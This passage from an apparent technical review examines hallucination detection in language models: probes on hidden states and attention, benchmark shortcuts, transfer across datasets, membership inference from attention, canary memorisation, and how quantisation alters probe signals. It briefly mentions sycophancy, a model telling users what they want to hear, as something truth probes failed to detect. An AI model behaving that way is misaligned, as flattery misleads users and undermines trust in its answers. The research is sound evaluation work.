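| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

The external-context score provides most of the signal. Adding P raises the token version's AUROC by only 0.009 to 0.019, though it helps the chunk version more.

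The researchers chose the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, the token version uses one head and ten feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation that particular late layers add too much stored knowledge.

They also tested the account by intervention. Replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, or multiplying the output of five feed-forward modules by ten, made truthful answers less probable. The same changes to nearby components had much less effect, so the model depends on these components when it answers truthfully. This is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because they don't involve a tenfold increase in a module's output.

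Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) reran the chunk version in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. It scored 0.747 for Llama 2 7B and 0.798 for Llama 2 13B on each model's own RAGTruth answers, close to the original figures. When both models read answers from all six RAGTruth generators, the 7B score barely changed, but the 13B score fell to 0.727.

On TRIVIA+, a new benchmark with much longer documents, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.593 and 0.600. ReDeEP has to store full attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the text length, so between 14% and 22% of the answers did not fit in the memory of a 95 GB graphics card and got a default score. If every comparison involving those answers had a 50% chance of being right, AUROC on the remaining answers would be only about 0.63 and 0.66. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge the answers, scored 0.766.

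### Methods since ReDeEP

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces both scores and no longer requires choosing heads and layers. It measures use of the source by swapping the retrieved documents for random ones and computing how far the next-token probabilities move. This tests dependence more directly than similarity to attended tokens does, but it requires another pass through the model. *LUMINA* measures use of memory by tracking how late in the network the final prediction forms, on the assumption that late changes reflect added knowledge.

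On RAGTruth, LUMINA beat ReDeEP on three of four models, by 0.007 to 0.051 in AUROC, and did slightly worse on Llama-3-8B. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset, where LUMINA scored 0.915 to 0.990 and ReDeEP 0.677 to 0.787. However, an entropy score that doesn't separate source from memory reached 0.910 on HalluRAG with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.915 for LUMINA.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether their scores measure what they are meant to. As expected, the memory score was higher without documents than with them, and the source score was higher for summaries than for question answering. All four checks passed on all four models. But with more than 65,000 tokens per test, even a small difference would pass, and a score that changes as expected can also respond to other things, such as how hard the next token is to predict.

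Lu and colleagues' TPA method, which divides each token's probability among seven contributors, addresses two other weaknesses. Its feed-forward contribution has a sign, so it distinguishes a module that raises the output token's probability from one that lowers it. TPA also totals the contributions by part of speech, because heavy reliance on feed-forward modules is normal for words like "the" and "of" but suspicious in a name. ReDeEP's average over tokens does not make this distinction.

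Detectors that don't try to isolate memory have improved too. Singh and colleagues' separate-reader method beat ReDeEP's published RAGTruth results by 0.065 to 0.103 in AUROC, but it used a trained classifier and had another complete hallucination detector among its inputs.

### Recognising training text from attention

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. AttenMIA does this with attention maps, on the theory that a model's attention is more stable on text it was trained on.

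One set of features compares each head's attention map with that of the same-numbered head in the next layer. The features are the correlation between the two maps, the size of their difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their rows, and the shift in the average position attended to. If half of a token's attention goes to token 1 and half to token 5, that average position is 3. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these features do not follow a single head through the network. They may still be useful as a distinctive record of how one particular model processes a text.

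The other set measures how much the attention maps change when tokens are dropped or replaced, or when an unrelated passage is added in front. In one place the paper predicts larger changes for texts the language model was trained on, and in another it predicts smaller ones. A small neural network learns whichever pattern is present from texts already known to be in or out of the language model's training data.

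Privacy audits usually measure the share of training texts found when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of other texts. On 32-token passages from WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, the first set of features found 84% to 94% of training texts across five models, with AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.997. The best earlier method, RECALL, averaged 17.5%. At 128 tokens, AttenMIA's average fell to 49%.

The results on MIMIR, which are for Pythia-6.9B with the second set of features, varied much more. MIMIR draws on the Pile, a public training corpus.

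| Type of text | AUROC | Training texts found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1.00 | 99.3% |
| GitHub | 1.00 | 95.4% |
| PubMed | 0.97 | 63.7% |
| arXiv | 0.94 | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.73 | 20.7% |
| Hacker News | 0.72 | 18.9% |
| General web pages | 0.71 | 6.3% |

On general web pages, compressing the text with an ordinary file-compression program and combining the result with the model's loss did just as well, at 6.4%.

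The high scores on WikiMIA call for particular caution. The benchmark takes its training texts from older Wikipedia pages and its non-training texts from pages about events after the models were trained. A classifier could therefore tell them apart by their dates, names and topics, all of which affect attention. RECALL's results are consistent with this, with an average AUROC of about 0.90 on WikiMIA but 0.55 on MIMIR.

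Three controls would help to rule this out:

- Train a classifier on the words alone, with no access to the model. If it also separates the groups, membership is not the only difference between them.
- Match the two groups by date, topic, length and source.
- Compute the same attention features with a model that trained on neither group. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

Zaree and colleagues report none of these. They did test Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, and AttenMIA's AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. They conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defence. But repetition is known to increase memorisation, so a signal that barely changes when duplicates are removed could also come from differences between the texts, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

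It is also unclear whether attention is the best signal for detecting training data. AttenMIA compares its method only with ones based on output probabilities, and comparable tests of hidden-state norms or movement between layers are hard to find. The closest work is the Isaac Barrow study, in which a classifier used layer-by-layer curves to separate correct recall from hallucination and succeeded 88% of the time. However, that classifier detects whether a model retrieved a fact, not whether a text was in its training data.

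### When measures of memorisation disagree

One way to know exactly what a model has memorised is to train it on canaries, made-up strings that appear nowhere else. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted 20 text and 20 image canaries in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then fine-tuned it on other data and measured whether its memory of the canaries had changed.

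The first measure was the average negative log-likelihood of the first 20 tokens of the target text, which rises as the text becomes less probable. The second was the same quantity for only the 13 tokens of the secret code inside that text. The third was the recall rate, which is how often the model reproduced the target exactly. The table shows the change in the first two measures after fine-tuning and the recall rate afterwards.

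| Case | First 20 tokens | Secret code | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-learned canaries, screenshot data | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Well-learned canaries, refusal data | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |
| Barely learned canaries, screenshot data | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% |

In the first case, the 20-token measure missed a real loss of recall because the damage was on the code's last token, outside the window. In the second, about 99% of the apparent damage was in the introductory words, and the code was intact. In the third, memory appeared to be returning on the 20-token measure, but the code as a whole had become less probable.

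Fan and colleagues picked these cases after the fact from 34 combinations of data and training length, so the cases do not show how often measures disagree. The loss of recall in the first case was small, with 7 failures in 60 attempts, all on three canaries. The study measures likelihood and output, not internal states, but it is relevant to white-box probes because a probe fitted to detect "memorised" text would learn a different target depending on which measure supplied its labels.

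### Can one signal serve both aims?

Recalling "Paris" gives an ungrounded answer when the Mars document is in the prompt, but a correct answer when there is no document. A rule that treats strong memory use as a warning would therefore raise a false alarm in the second case, even if it measured memory use perfectly.

*FACTUM* provides some evidence that the relationship between memory use and hallucination can change direction. It had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and tried to detect wrong citations. It measured memory use by the norm of the feed-forward update at the citation number. Correct citations had larger updates, whereas ReDeEP associates strong feed-forward influence with hallucination. ReDeEP's scores, refitted for this task using three classifiers on each model, had AUROCs of 0.536 to 0.668. Perplexity did better in five of the six cases, with 0.638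 on the smaller model and 0.670 on the larger. *FACTUM*'s own four scores reached 0.682 to 0.737.

The reversal is less clear-cut than it looks, because the two methods measure different things, and a large update can change the next-token probabilities less than a small one. It is also doubtful that the update at a citation number reflects stored facts, since the model could not have learned in training which of 15 newly retrieved documents is number 2. *FACTUM* interprets the larger updates as memory confirming what the documents say, but they could equally reflect a more confident choice of number.

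A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed, vary only the document, and label each answer separately for support and truth. *RAGognizer* (2026) comes fairly close. It fine-tunes a model together with a built-in hallucination detector, using answers that come with a source. It then tests this and other detectors with documents that agree with the model's stored knowledge, documents that contradict it, and no document. Every detector did much worse without a document. *RAGognizer* came second in that condition, with an AUROC of 0.693, so what it had learned about unsupported answers carried over only partly to answers from memory.

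## What reported detection scores measure

A probe's AUROC on a benchmark measures how well the probe separates two groups of answers, which may differ in wording, length or topic as well as in truth. A probe that learns from labels will use whichever differences separate the groups best. If those differences are specific to its dataset, the probe can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. A failure after quantisation is therefore hard to interpret unless the probe worked on new text before quantisation.

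### Benchmarks that supply the answers

Many benchmarks come with a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question. Researchers feed these ready-made answers to the model, a procedure called teacher forcing, and record its internal signals. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request, so they may differ from the correct ones in style.

*PARALLAX* evaluates 22 detection methods on six datasets. It tests all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. For the four datasets that supply the answers, the researchers ran a control that compared the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers without using a language model. The control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The researchers flag any method that scores within 0.05 of the control, because its score is likely a product of how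 the benchmark was built.

They also removed the problem directly on HaluEval by using freely generated answers instead of the supplied ones. The AUROC of their own probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. DRIFT is a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. It is unrelated to a method of the same name that Bhatnagar and colleagues published in January 2026.

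The second test is better evidence than the first because the text comparison uses the reference answer, which a detector never has. A high score on that comparison shows that the texts differ, but not that a probe used the difference. On HaluEval, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 in this study, whereas Aiersilan's linear probes scored at least 0.997, so even the inflated scores depend heavily on the set-up.

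The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that models wrote freely and people or an automated judge later labelled. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for these two and for TruthfulQA, where the control was weakest.

| Method | Trained on labels | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
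| MIND | no | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | no | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift (cosine distance between two layers) | no | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text comparison (control) | no | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

SAPLMA and DRIFT are both trained on labels and use the upper layers. Labels let a probe learn whether a higher value of a signal indicates a hallucination or a correct answer. HalluShift fixes this direction in advance, and its score of 0.31 on HaluBench would have been 0.69 with the sign reversed. On the same benchmark, a single-layer version of DRIFT scored 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. The differences between layers that DRIFT uses seem to add nothing, since a probe on the plain hidden states from the same layers averaged 0.883 over the twelve models, against 0.879 for DRIFT.

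However, these results are less clear than the paper suggests. The main results list the control's HaluBench score as 0.77, but a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. If 0.77 is right, HaluBench also has a wording problem, and MIND does worse than a plain comparison of texts. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scores only 0.04 above the control, so it fails the researchers' own test.

The near-chance results on RAGTruth are also only weak evidence that hidden states contain no signal. The paper reports scores of 0.43 to 0.57 for every method, but its results include a 0.78 for the probe on variance across sampled answers. The experiment used 500 RAGTruth answers for fitting and testing combined, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs on this model. All twelve models ran with 4-bit weights, so these scores are not a full-precision baseline.

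### The answer-only audit

Removing the source text is a simple way to test whether a probe uses it. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, presented at ICML in 2026, Magata and Shimomura did this for probes that follow hidden states or decoded predictions through the layers. They ran the model on each answer by itself, then with the question, then with both the question and the source.

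For a stress test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote wrong answers after receiving the question, the source and the correct answer. Probes given only the answer did nearly as well as probes given the full input. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicate that the signal came from the answers' wording rather than a simple leak in the processing.

The second test used *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of financial questions about long documents. A hidden-state probe given the source document scored 0.97 for area under the precision–recall curve. This measure resembles AUROC, but its baseline is the share of answers in the class being detected, not 0.5. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the score above the baseline, so the source added only a little. If half the answers belonged to that class, the probe would score about 0.88 without the source. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and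 there is no source, the answer alone was a much weaker signal.

This undermines many claims that a probe detects ungrounded answers, because grounding is a relation between an answer and a source. Suppose a model is asked where the 2024 Olympics were held and answers "Paris". An ordinary article about the Games supports that answer and a document that places them on Mars does not, but a probe that relies only on the answer would score it the same both times. The evidence that a probe detects grounding is therefore how much better it performs with the source than without it, not its total score.

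The answer-only signal may reflect real detection of factual errors rather than an artefact. For example, a model's stored knowledge might be enough to flag the claim that Cape Town has hosted the Olympics as false. But a probe that relies on this signal would still miss a true answer that contradicts the document.

This audit does not directly apply to probes on source attention, because they cannot run without a source. These probes can still pick up cues from the answer. For example, the lookback ratio changes with the answer's length.

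### Answers the model writes itself

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether a signal found in supplied answers also works on a model's own. They first studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with supplied answers, where a linear probe averaged 0.952. Much of its signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and factual answers:

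δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(factual).

Projecting the hidden states onto δ gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing δ from them gave 0.499. Answer length alone scored at most 0.610, so length does not explain the result.

They then labelled 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B itself wrote to TruthfulQA questions, and 370 of the answers were hallucinated. δ from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on this set. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of −0.095.

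Lee and colleagues contrast this 0.477 with 0.943 for supplied answers, but 0.943 is the score of a full probe, not of δ alone. In their main experiments, δ scored 0.815 on TruthfulQA with the base version of the same model, so the fairer comparison is a fall from about 0.8 to chance. This is still a large drop, although it comes from a small pilot with one model and one dataset. A high score on supplied answers is therefore little evidence that the same probe will work on answers the model writes.

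Benchmark answers can differ from those in ordinary use in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model being probed may not have written them, and the wrong ones may have been made wrong on purpose. HaluEval's supplied answers differ in both ways. RAGTruth's wrong answers are genuine mistakes, even when a different model reads them later.

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, avoids both problems because it compares detectors on answers that each model wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers, and the benchmark excludes cases where the model declined to answer. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.1-8B. PRISM is a supervised hidden-state probe that uses a prompt to bring out information about truthfulness.

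| Method | Question answering | RAGTruth | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| ICR Probe | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

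These are probably the most realistic scores for comparing methods, and they are well below the scores of at least 0.95 that are common on supplied answers. SAPLMA beats perplexity in every column, but by only 0.02 to 0.10. No method is best in every column. EigenScore has the highest score on code, 0.72, but is close to chance on summaries, at 0.51.

Rankings also change with the model. On RAGTruth, PRISM scored highest with Llama-3.1-8B, but with Qwen3-8B it scored 0.60 and MIND scored 0.79. *PARALLAX* reimplemented MIND with a different rule for producing training labels and reported a score of 0.51 on the same dataset. The ICR Probe's scores here are far below the 0.73 to 0.84 reported in its original paper. It is therefore hard to judge how well a method performs without knowing how the researchers built and tested it.

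Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so their scores measure detection on new answers from the dataset used for training, not on unfamiliar datasets.

### Shortcuts through the task and the question

Using a model's own answers does not remove every shortcut. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that hallucination rates differ greatly between these tasks. For Llama-2-7B, the rate was 86% for structured data, 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

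A rule that marks every description of structured data as hallucinated and everything else as correct had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for the token version of ReDeEP, which scores the use of source and memory separately. Structured-data prompts contain JSON, which is very easy to detect from hidden states. A linear probe on the last layer identified the task with an AUROC of 1.0.

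Pooling answers from different tasks can make a useless detector look good. Suppose two tasks have equal numbers of answers, and 90% are hallucinated in the first and 10% in the second. A rule that scores every answer in the first task 1 and every answer in the second 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot tell hallucinated answers from the others within either task.

Scores fall when the results are split by task. On Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's pooled score of 0.732 dropped to 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for structured data. A plain logistic regression on hidden states did better, at 0.690, 0.638 and 0.656, but still scored much lower than its pooled 0.795. The regression therefore detects something beyond the task, but its pooled score exaggerates how much.

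The question itself can also be a shortcut. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that predict an error before the model answers. They describe three ways in which such a probe can succeed without any information about what the model knows:

- The model may be strong in one subject and weak in another. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's success rate in many subjects was close to 0 or 1.
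- A question with two options gives a guesser at least a 50% chance, while an open question gives almost none. HaluEval, HotpotQA and Mintaka mix question types in this way.
- An answer key may be incomplete. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and a probe can learn which subjects have such gaps.

Seo and colleagues measure the effect by estimating how well information about the question alone predicts errors, then subtracting this from the probe's performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. Van Dijk's probe kept much of its signal when it read only the prompt, which is consistent with this conclusion.

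The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information contribute separately, which is only approximately true when they overlap. Information about the question is also useful in itself. If a model is bad at history, a warning on history questions helps as long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same, but it cannot identify the one wrong answer among ten about history.

### What happens on a new dataset

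The direct way to test whether a probe relies on shortcuts is to use it on different kinds of questions or texts from those it was fitted on, a change called domain shift. Ostmeier and colleagues compared four kinds of features on five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. They drew 30,000 training examples from each of three datasets: quiz questions, questions that require combining several passages, and medical multiple-choice questions. They fitted the same type of logistic regression to each kind of feature, then tested it on the dataset used for fitting and on others. They used two more datasets, on fact-checking and maths, only for testing.

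| Features | AUROC on the same dataset | Loss on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy of each head (HeadEntropy) | 0.867 | 0.131 |
| Lookback ratio of each head | 0.818 | 0.176 |
| ICR score of each layer | 0.767 | 0.274 |
| Final-layer hidden state | 0.868 | 0.299 |

Subtracting the losses leaves about 0.74 for entropy, 0.64 for the lookback ratio, 0.49 for ICR and 0.57 for hidden states. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers that reflect topic and format as well as truth, so a probe on it can fit one dataset in many ways. This is a plausible reason for hidden states' large loss, but the experiment did not test it. Using the final layer may also have disadvantaged hidden states, since it is often not the best layer.

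The hidden-state figure needs particular caution. A loss of 0.299 from 0.868 would leave 0.569, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.739 for a hidden-state probe moved to another dataset. The averages may cover different combinations of models and datasets, but as reported, they lead to opposite conclusions about whether entropy transfers better.

On a new dataset, the trained HeadEntropy probe scored within 0.001 of a plain average of entropy over all heads, which needs no labels. Training improved the probe's score only on data similar to its training data.

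Dubanowska and colleagues also found large drops in scores. They fitted probes on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The score for logistic regression fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and the score for SAPLMA fell from 0.749 to 0.552. ReDeEP has few fitted parameters, but it still depends on the choice of heads and layers. With Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

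They also fitted probes on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested them on another, where logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56. These scores are weak evidence that the probes fail to transfer, because the same probes reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were fitted on. The researchers had chosen the layer for its pooled score, so it may have been good for recognising the task but poor for detecting hallucinations.

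Other studies also report poor transfer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) concludes that detectors trained in one domain do not generalise to others. Lee and colleagues found that the δ directions of their three datasets had an average cosine of only about 0.12 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). *PARALLAX* tested DRIFT on transfers between six datasets, and only one of the 30 transfers scored above 0.61. Three scored below 0.35, which means the probe's ranking was largely reversed. The same happened to several of Singh and colleagues' signals on a new benchmark.

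### Where probes do transfer

The best evidence against a general failure comes from *Grounding Probes*, in which a separate model reads the source, the question and the finished answer. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers and tested it with four such reader models. AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, whereas *PARALLAX* found almost every method near chance on the same benchmark.

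Pooling tasks explains only a small part of this. Within single tasks, the probes scored 0.858 to 0.870 on questions, 0.861 to 0.880 on structured data and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. Answer length also explains little of it. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

The details of the method probably account for much of the difference from the earlier failures. When each approach used its best layer, averaging the hidden state over the whole answer beat reading the second-last token by at least 0.10 AUROC. Middle layers beat the last one by 0.054 to 0.078. Limiting how closely the probe could fit the training data also helped. With every coordinate and a default penalty on large weights, one probe separated its training answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, but the four readers scored only 0.786 to 0.851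 on new answers. Compressing the states to 512 numbers raised those scores to between 0.879 and 0.894, and a stronger penalty chosen on the training data worked slightly better still. A near-chance score from a probe with few examples and many inputs can therefore reflect overfitting.

The probes also transferred to answers from models left out of their training data. Leaving out one of the six models that generated RAGTruth's answers changed AUROC by at most about 0.02 on average, in either direction. All six models date from 2023, so AUROC could fall further on answers from newer models.

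Probes trained on RAGTruth, with no training on HaluEval, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. These probes cannot have learned a quirk found only in HaluEval, so their scores on questions are better evidence that they detect hallucination than high scores after training on HaluEval would be. But the two benchmarks could share a quirk such as answer length, since hallucinated answers tend to be longer in both and the length check covered only RAGTruth. Testing with the answers alone would show how much the probes use the source.

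Chuang and colleagues' lookback probe also kept an AUROC above 0.8 when transferred between question answering and summarisation, provided the hallucinated spans were already marked. For factual statements, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the domains together gave high scores on every dataset, so one direction can serve several domains if the training data include them. This is a weaker result than transfer to an unseen domain.

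Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated versions of the statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. A builder who chose a layer only by its score on the original statements could have picked one of the early layers and missed the problem unless they also tested negated statements.

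## How quantisation changes the numbers a probe reads

How much quantisation disturbs a frozen probe depends on the direction of the rounding error as well as its size.

### Rounding to a grid

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest point on a grid. In the simplest version, the grid points are whole multiples of a scale factor s:

x̂ = s · round(x / s), with s = (largest absolute value) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),

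where b is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.70, s is 0.1, and the weights become 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. No error is larger than half of s. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127 and s falls to 0.0055, so the largest possible error is about 18 times smaller.

If the last weight were −7.0, s would be 1 and the other three weights would become 0. One outlier makes the grid too coarse for every other number that shares its scale. Many methods therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale.

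### Which formats round activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs, including hidden states, queries, keys and values. Some formats round them and others round only the stored weights.

| Format | What it rounds | How it limits the error |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, as in the LLM.int8() method | Weights, and activations inside matrix multiplications | Keeps activation coordinates with outliers at 16 bits |
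| NF4 | Weights only, to 4 bits | Places its 16 grid points closer together near zero, where most weights lie |
| GPTQ | Weights only | Rounds weights column by column and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, using sample text |
| AWQ | Weights only | Enlarges the weights that multiply large activations before rounding, and shrinks those activations to match |
| 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) | Both | Varies; some versions move part of the outliers' size from the activations into the weights |
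| Quantised key-value cache | Stored keys and values of earlier tokens | Gives groups of keys or values their own scales |

INT8 means 8-bit integers, so the label does not show whether a system rounds activations. Weight-only formats usually leave activations at 16 bits, but the activation values still change because the model computes every activation with rounded weights.

Quantising the key-value cache introduces errors into the stored keys and values but does not change the model's weights. Errors in the keys change the attention weights, and errors in the values change each head's output. A probe test that runs a finished answer through the model in a single pass may use freshly computed keys and values instead of the cached ones, so it could miss these errors altogether.

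### Outliers in the activations

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that activations are harder to round than weights because they contain larger outliers. Massive activations are the extreme case. On an 8-bit grid, the hidden state (1000, 1, −1, 2) has a scale of 7.9, so its last three coordinates all become 0. If all the tokens in a text share one scale, small coordinates in every other token also become 0. Llama 3 avoids this by using a separate scale for each row of the activation matrix, though hardware support for that is limited. A separate scale does not help the other coordinates of the token that contains the outlier.

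The residual stream is especially hard to quantise. *FPTQuant* (2025) notes that models normalise the input to each module but not the stream itself, so its size can vary greatly between tokens. According to *PhaseQuant* (2026), a sudden, very large update can set the scale for the whole sum, so the smaller values from earlier layers lose precision.

One remedy is to rotate the vectors before rounding, which spreads a large value over many coordinates. A single value of 1,000 can become 4,096 values of about 15.6, which cuts the scale by a factor of 64. Some methods build the rotation into the model's weights, so the residual stream uses rotated coordinates. A frozen linear probe would then multiply its weights by the wrong coordinates, even without any rounding. Rotating the probe's weight vector w in the same way corrects this mismatch. The rotation doesn't change norms or attention weights.

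Outlier activations matter even when only the weights are rounded, because a large activation multiplies the error in its weights. *DecDEC* (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B by restoring the original 16-bit weights one input channel at a time. The output error fell rapidly when the channels with the largest activations were restored first, and much more slowly when the order was random.

### How the error reaches each signal

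The results in this subsection come from algebra and invented numbers, not measurements on models. Let h be the full-precision hidden state and h + d the quantised one.

Quantisation shifts a linear probe's score, before the logistic function, by exactly w · d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the error in the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a norm of 100, and d has a norm of 5. In the worst case, d points along w and the score shifts by 5‖w‖. If d points in a random direction, the typical shift is 5‖w‖/√4096, or about 0.08‖w‖. The scores of random vectors of norm 100 would have a standard deviation of about 1.56‖w‖, so the typical random shift is about 5% of that spread, and the worst-case shift is more than three times the spread.

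The norm of the hidden state h is sensitive mainly to errors along h. If the norm is 100, an error of 5 along h changes it by 5%, while an error of 5 at right angles to h increases it to √(100² + 5²) ≈ 100.125, a change of only 0.125%. Random errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to h, so they hardly affect the norm.

Quantisation errors from earlier layers mostly cancel in scores based on the change between layers, hₗ − hₗ₋₁, because the residual stream carries them into both states. The error that the layer itself adds remains, and it can be large relative to a small change. An error of norm 2 is 20% of a change of norm 10, but only 2% of a state of norm 100.

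For attention, the error first changes the raw scores (logits) that enter the softmax. The derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of token i is

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ (log pᵢ + H).

This derivative is zero when attention is perfectly even and approaches zero as one token takes all the weight, but it can be substantial in between. In the earlier example, a head has 0.9 of its weight on an attention sink and an entropy of 0.79 nats. The derivative for the sink's logit is −0.61, so raising that logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.06, or 8%. An error in the sink's key could therefore change the head's entropy even if the relative weights of the other tokens stayed the same.

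Source attention, S, reacts in a similar way. If every source token's logit rises by a small amount δ, S rises by about S(1 − S)δ. For a head with 0.6 of its attention weight on the source, a rise of 0.1 in those logits increases S by about 0.024. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither score.

These changes are gradual, but some probes also select heads or tokens, and a selection can switch abruptly. RAUQ picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token. If the top two heads average 0.41 and 0.40, an error that shifts their difference by slightly more than 0.01 can make RAUQ choose the other head, whose weights on individual tokens may be quite different. ReDeEP uses only the most-attended 10% of source tokens, so a tiny change in attention near the cut-off can replace one token's vector with another's. SinkProbe is less affected because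 it sorts its sink scores, and the sorted list barely changes when two nearly equal scores swap places.

### Measured errors

An error of 5% may be optimistic for 4-bit models. *SPEAR* (2026) reports average cosine similarities to full precision of about 0.85 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.92 for one with 7 billion, using 4-bit weights with one scale per channel. If the error is at right angles to the original vector, those figures correspond to errors of 62% and 43%. Using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights would reduce the error. The error also varied a lot between inputs. GPTQ and AWQ reduced the average but left most of this variation, so the error on some answers may be high even when the average is low.

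In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) take the most detailed look inside quantised models. They used GPTQ to quantise the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, then asked the models for simple facts such as a person's place of birth. Much of their analysis covers questions that the 16-bit model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong, so it probably overstates the damage quantisation does on ordinary questions.

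Even on those questions, attention entropy at 4 bits was only slightly higher than at 16 bits, and the most active 1% of feed-forward neurons stayed largely the same. At 2 bits, entropy was high in every layer, the overlap between the most active neurons fell to about 0.1, and more than 30% of the inputs to the feed-forward gates changed sign. The 2-bit model's accuracy on these facts was close to zero, so a probe on it would be reading a model that has stopped working rather than a noisier version of the 4-bit one.

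The researchers also compared the 50 main directions of the error with the 50 main directions of the original hidden states, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same subspace). The overlap was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits. By their formula, two unrelated sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score only about 0.01. The 4-bit error therefore seems to fall on the model's main directions much more than chance would predict, even though the researchers describe it as resembling random noise. If so, the random-direction estimate for a linear probe may be too optimistic.

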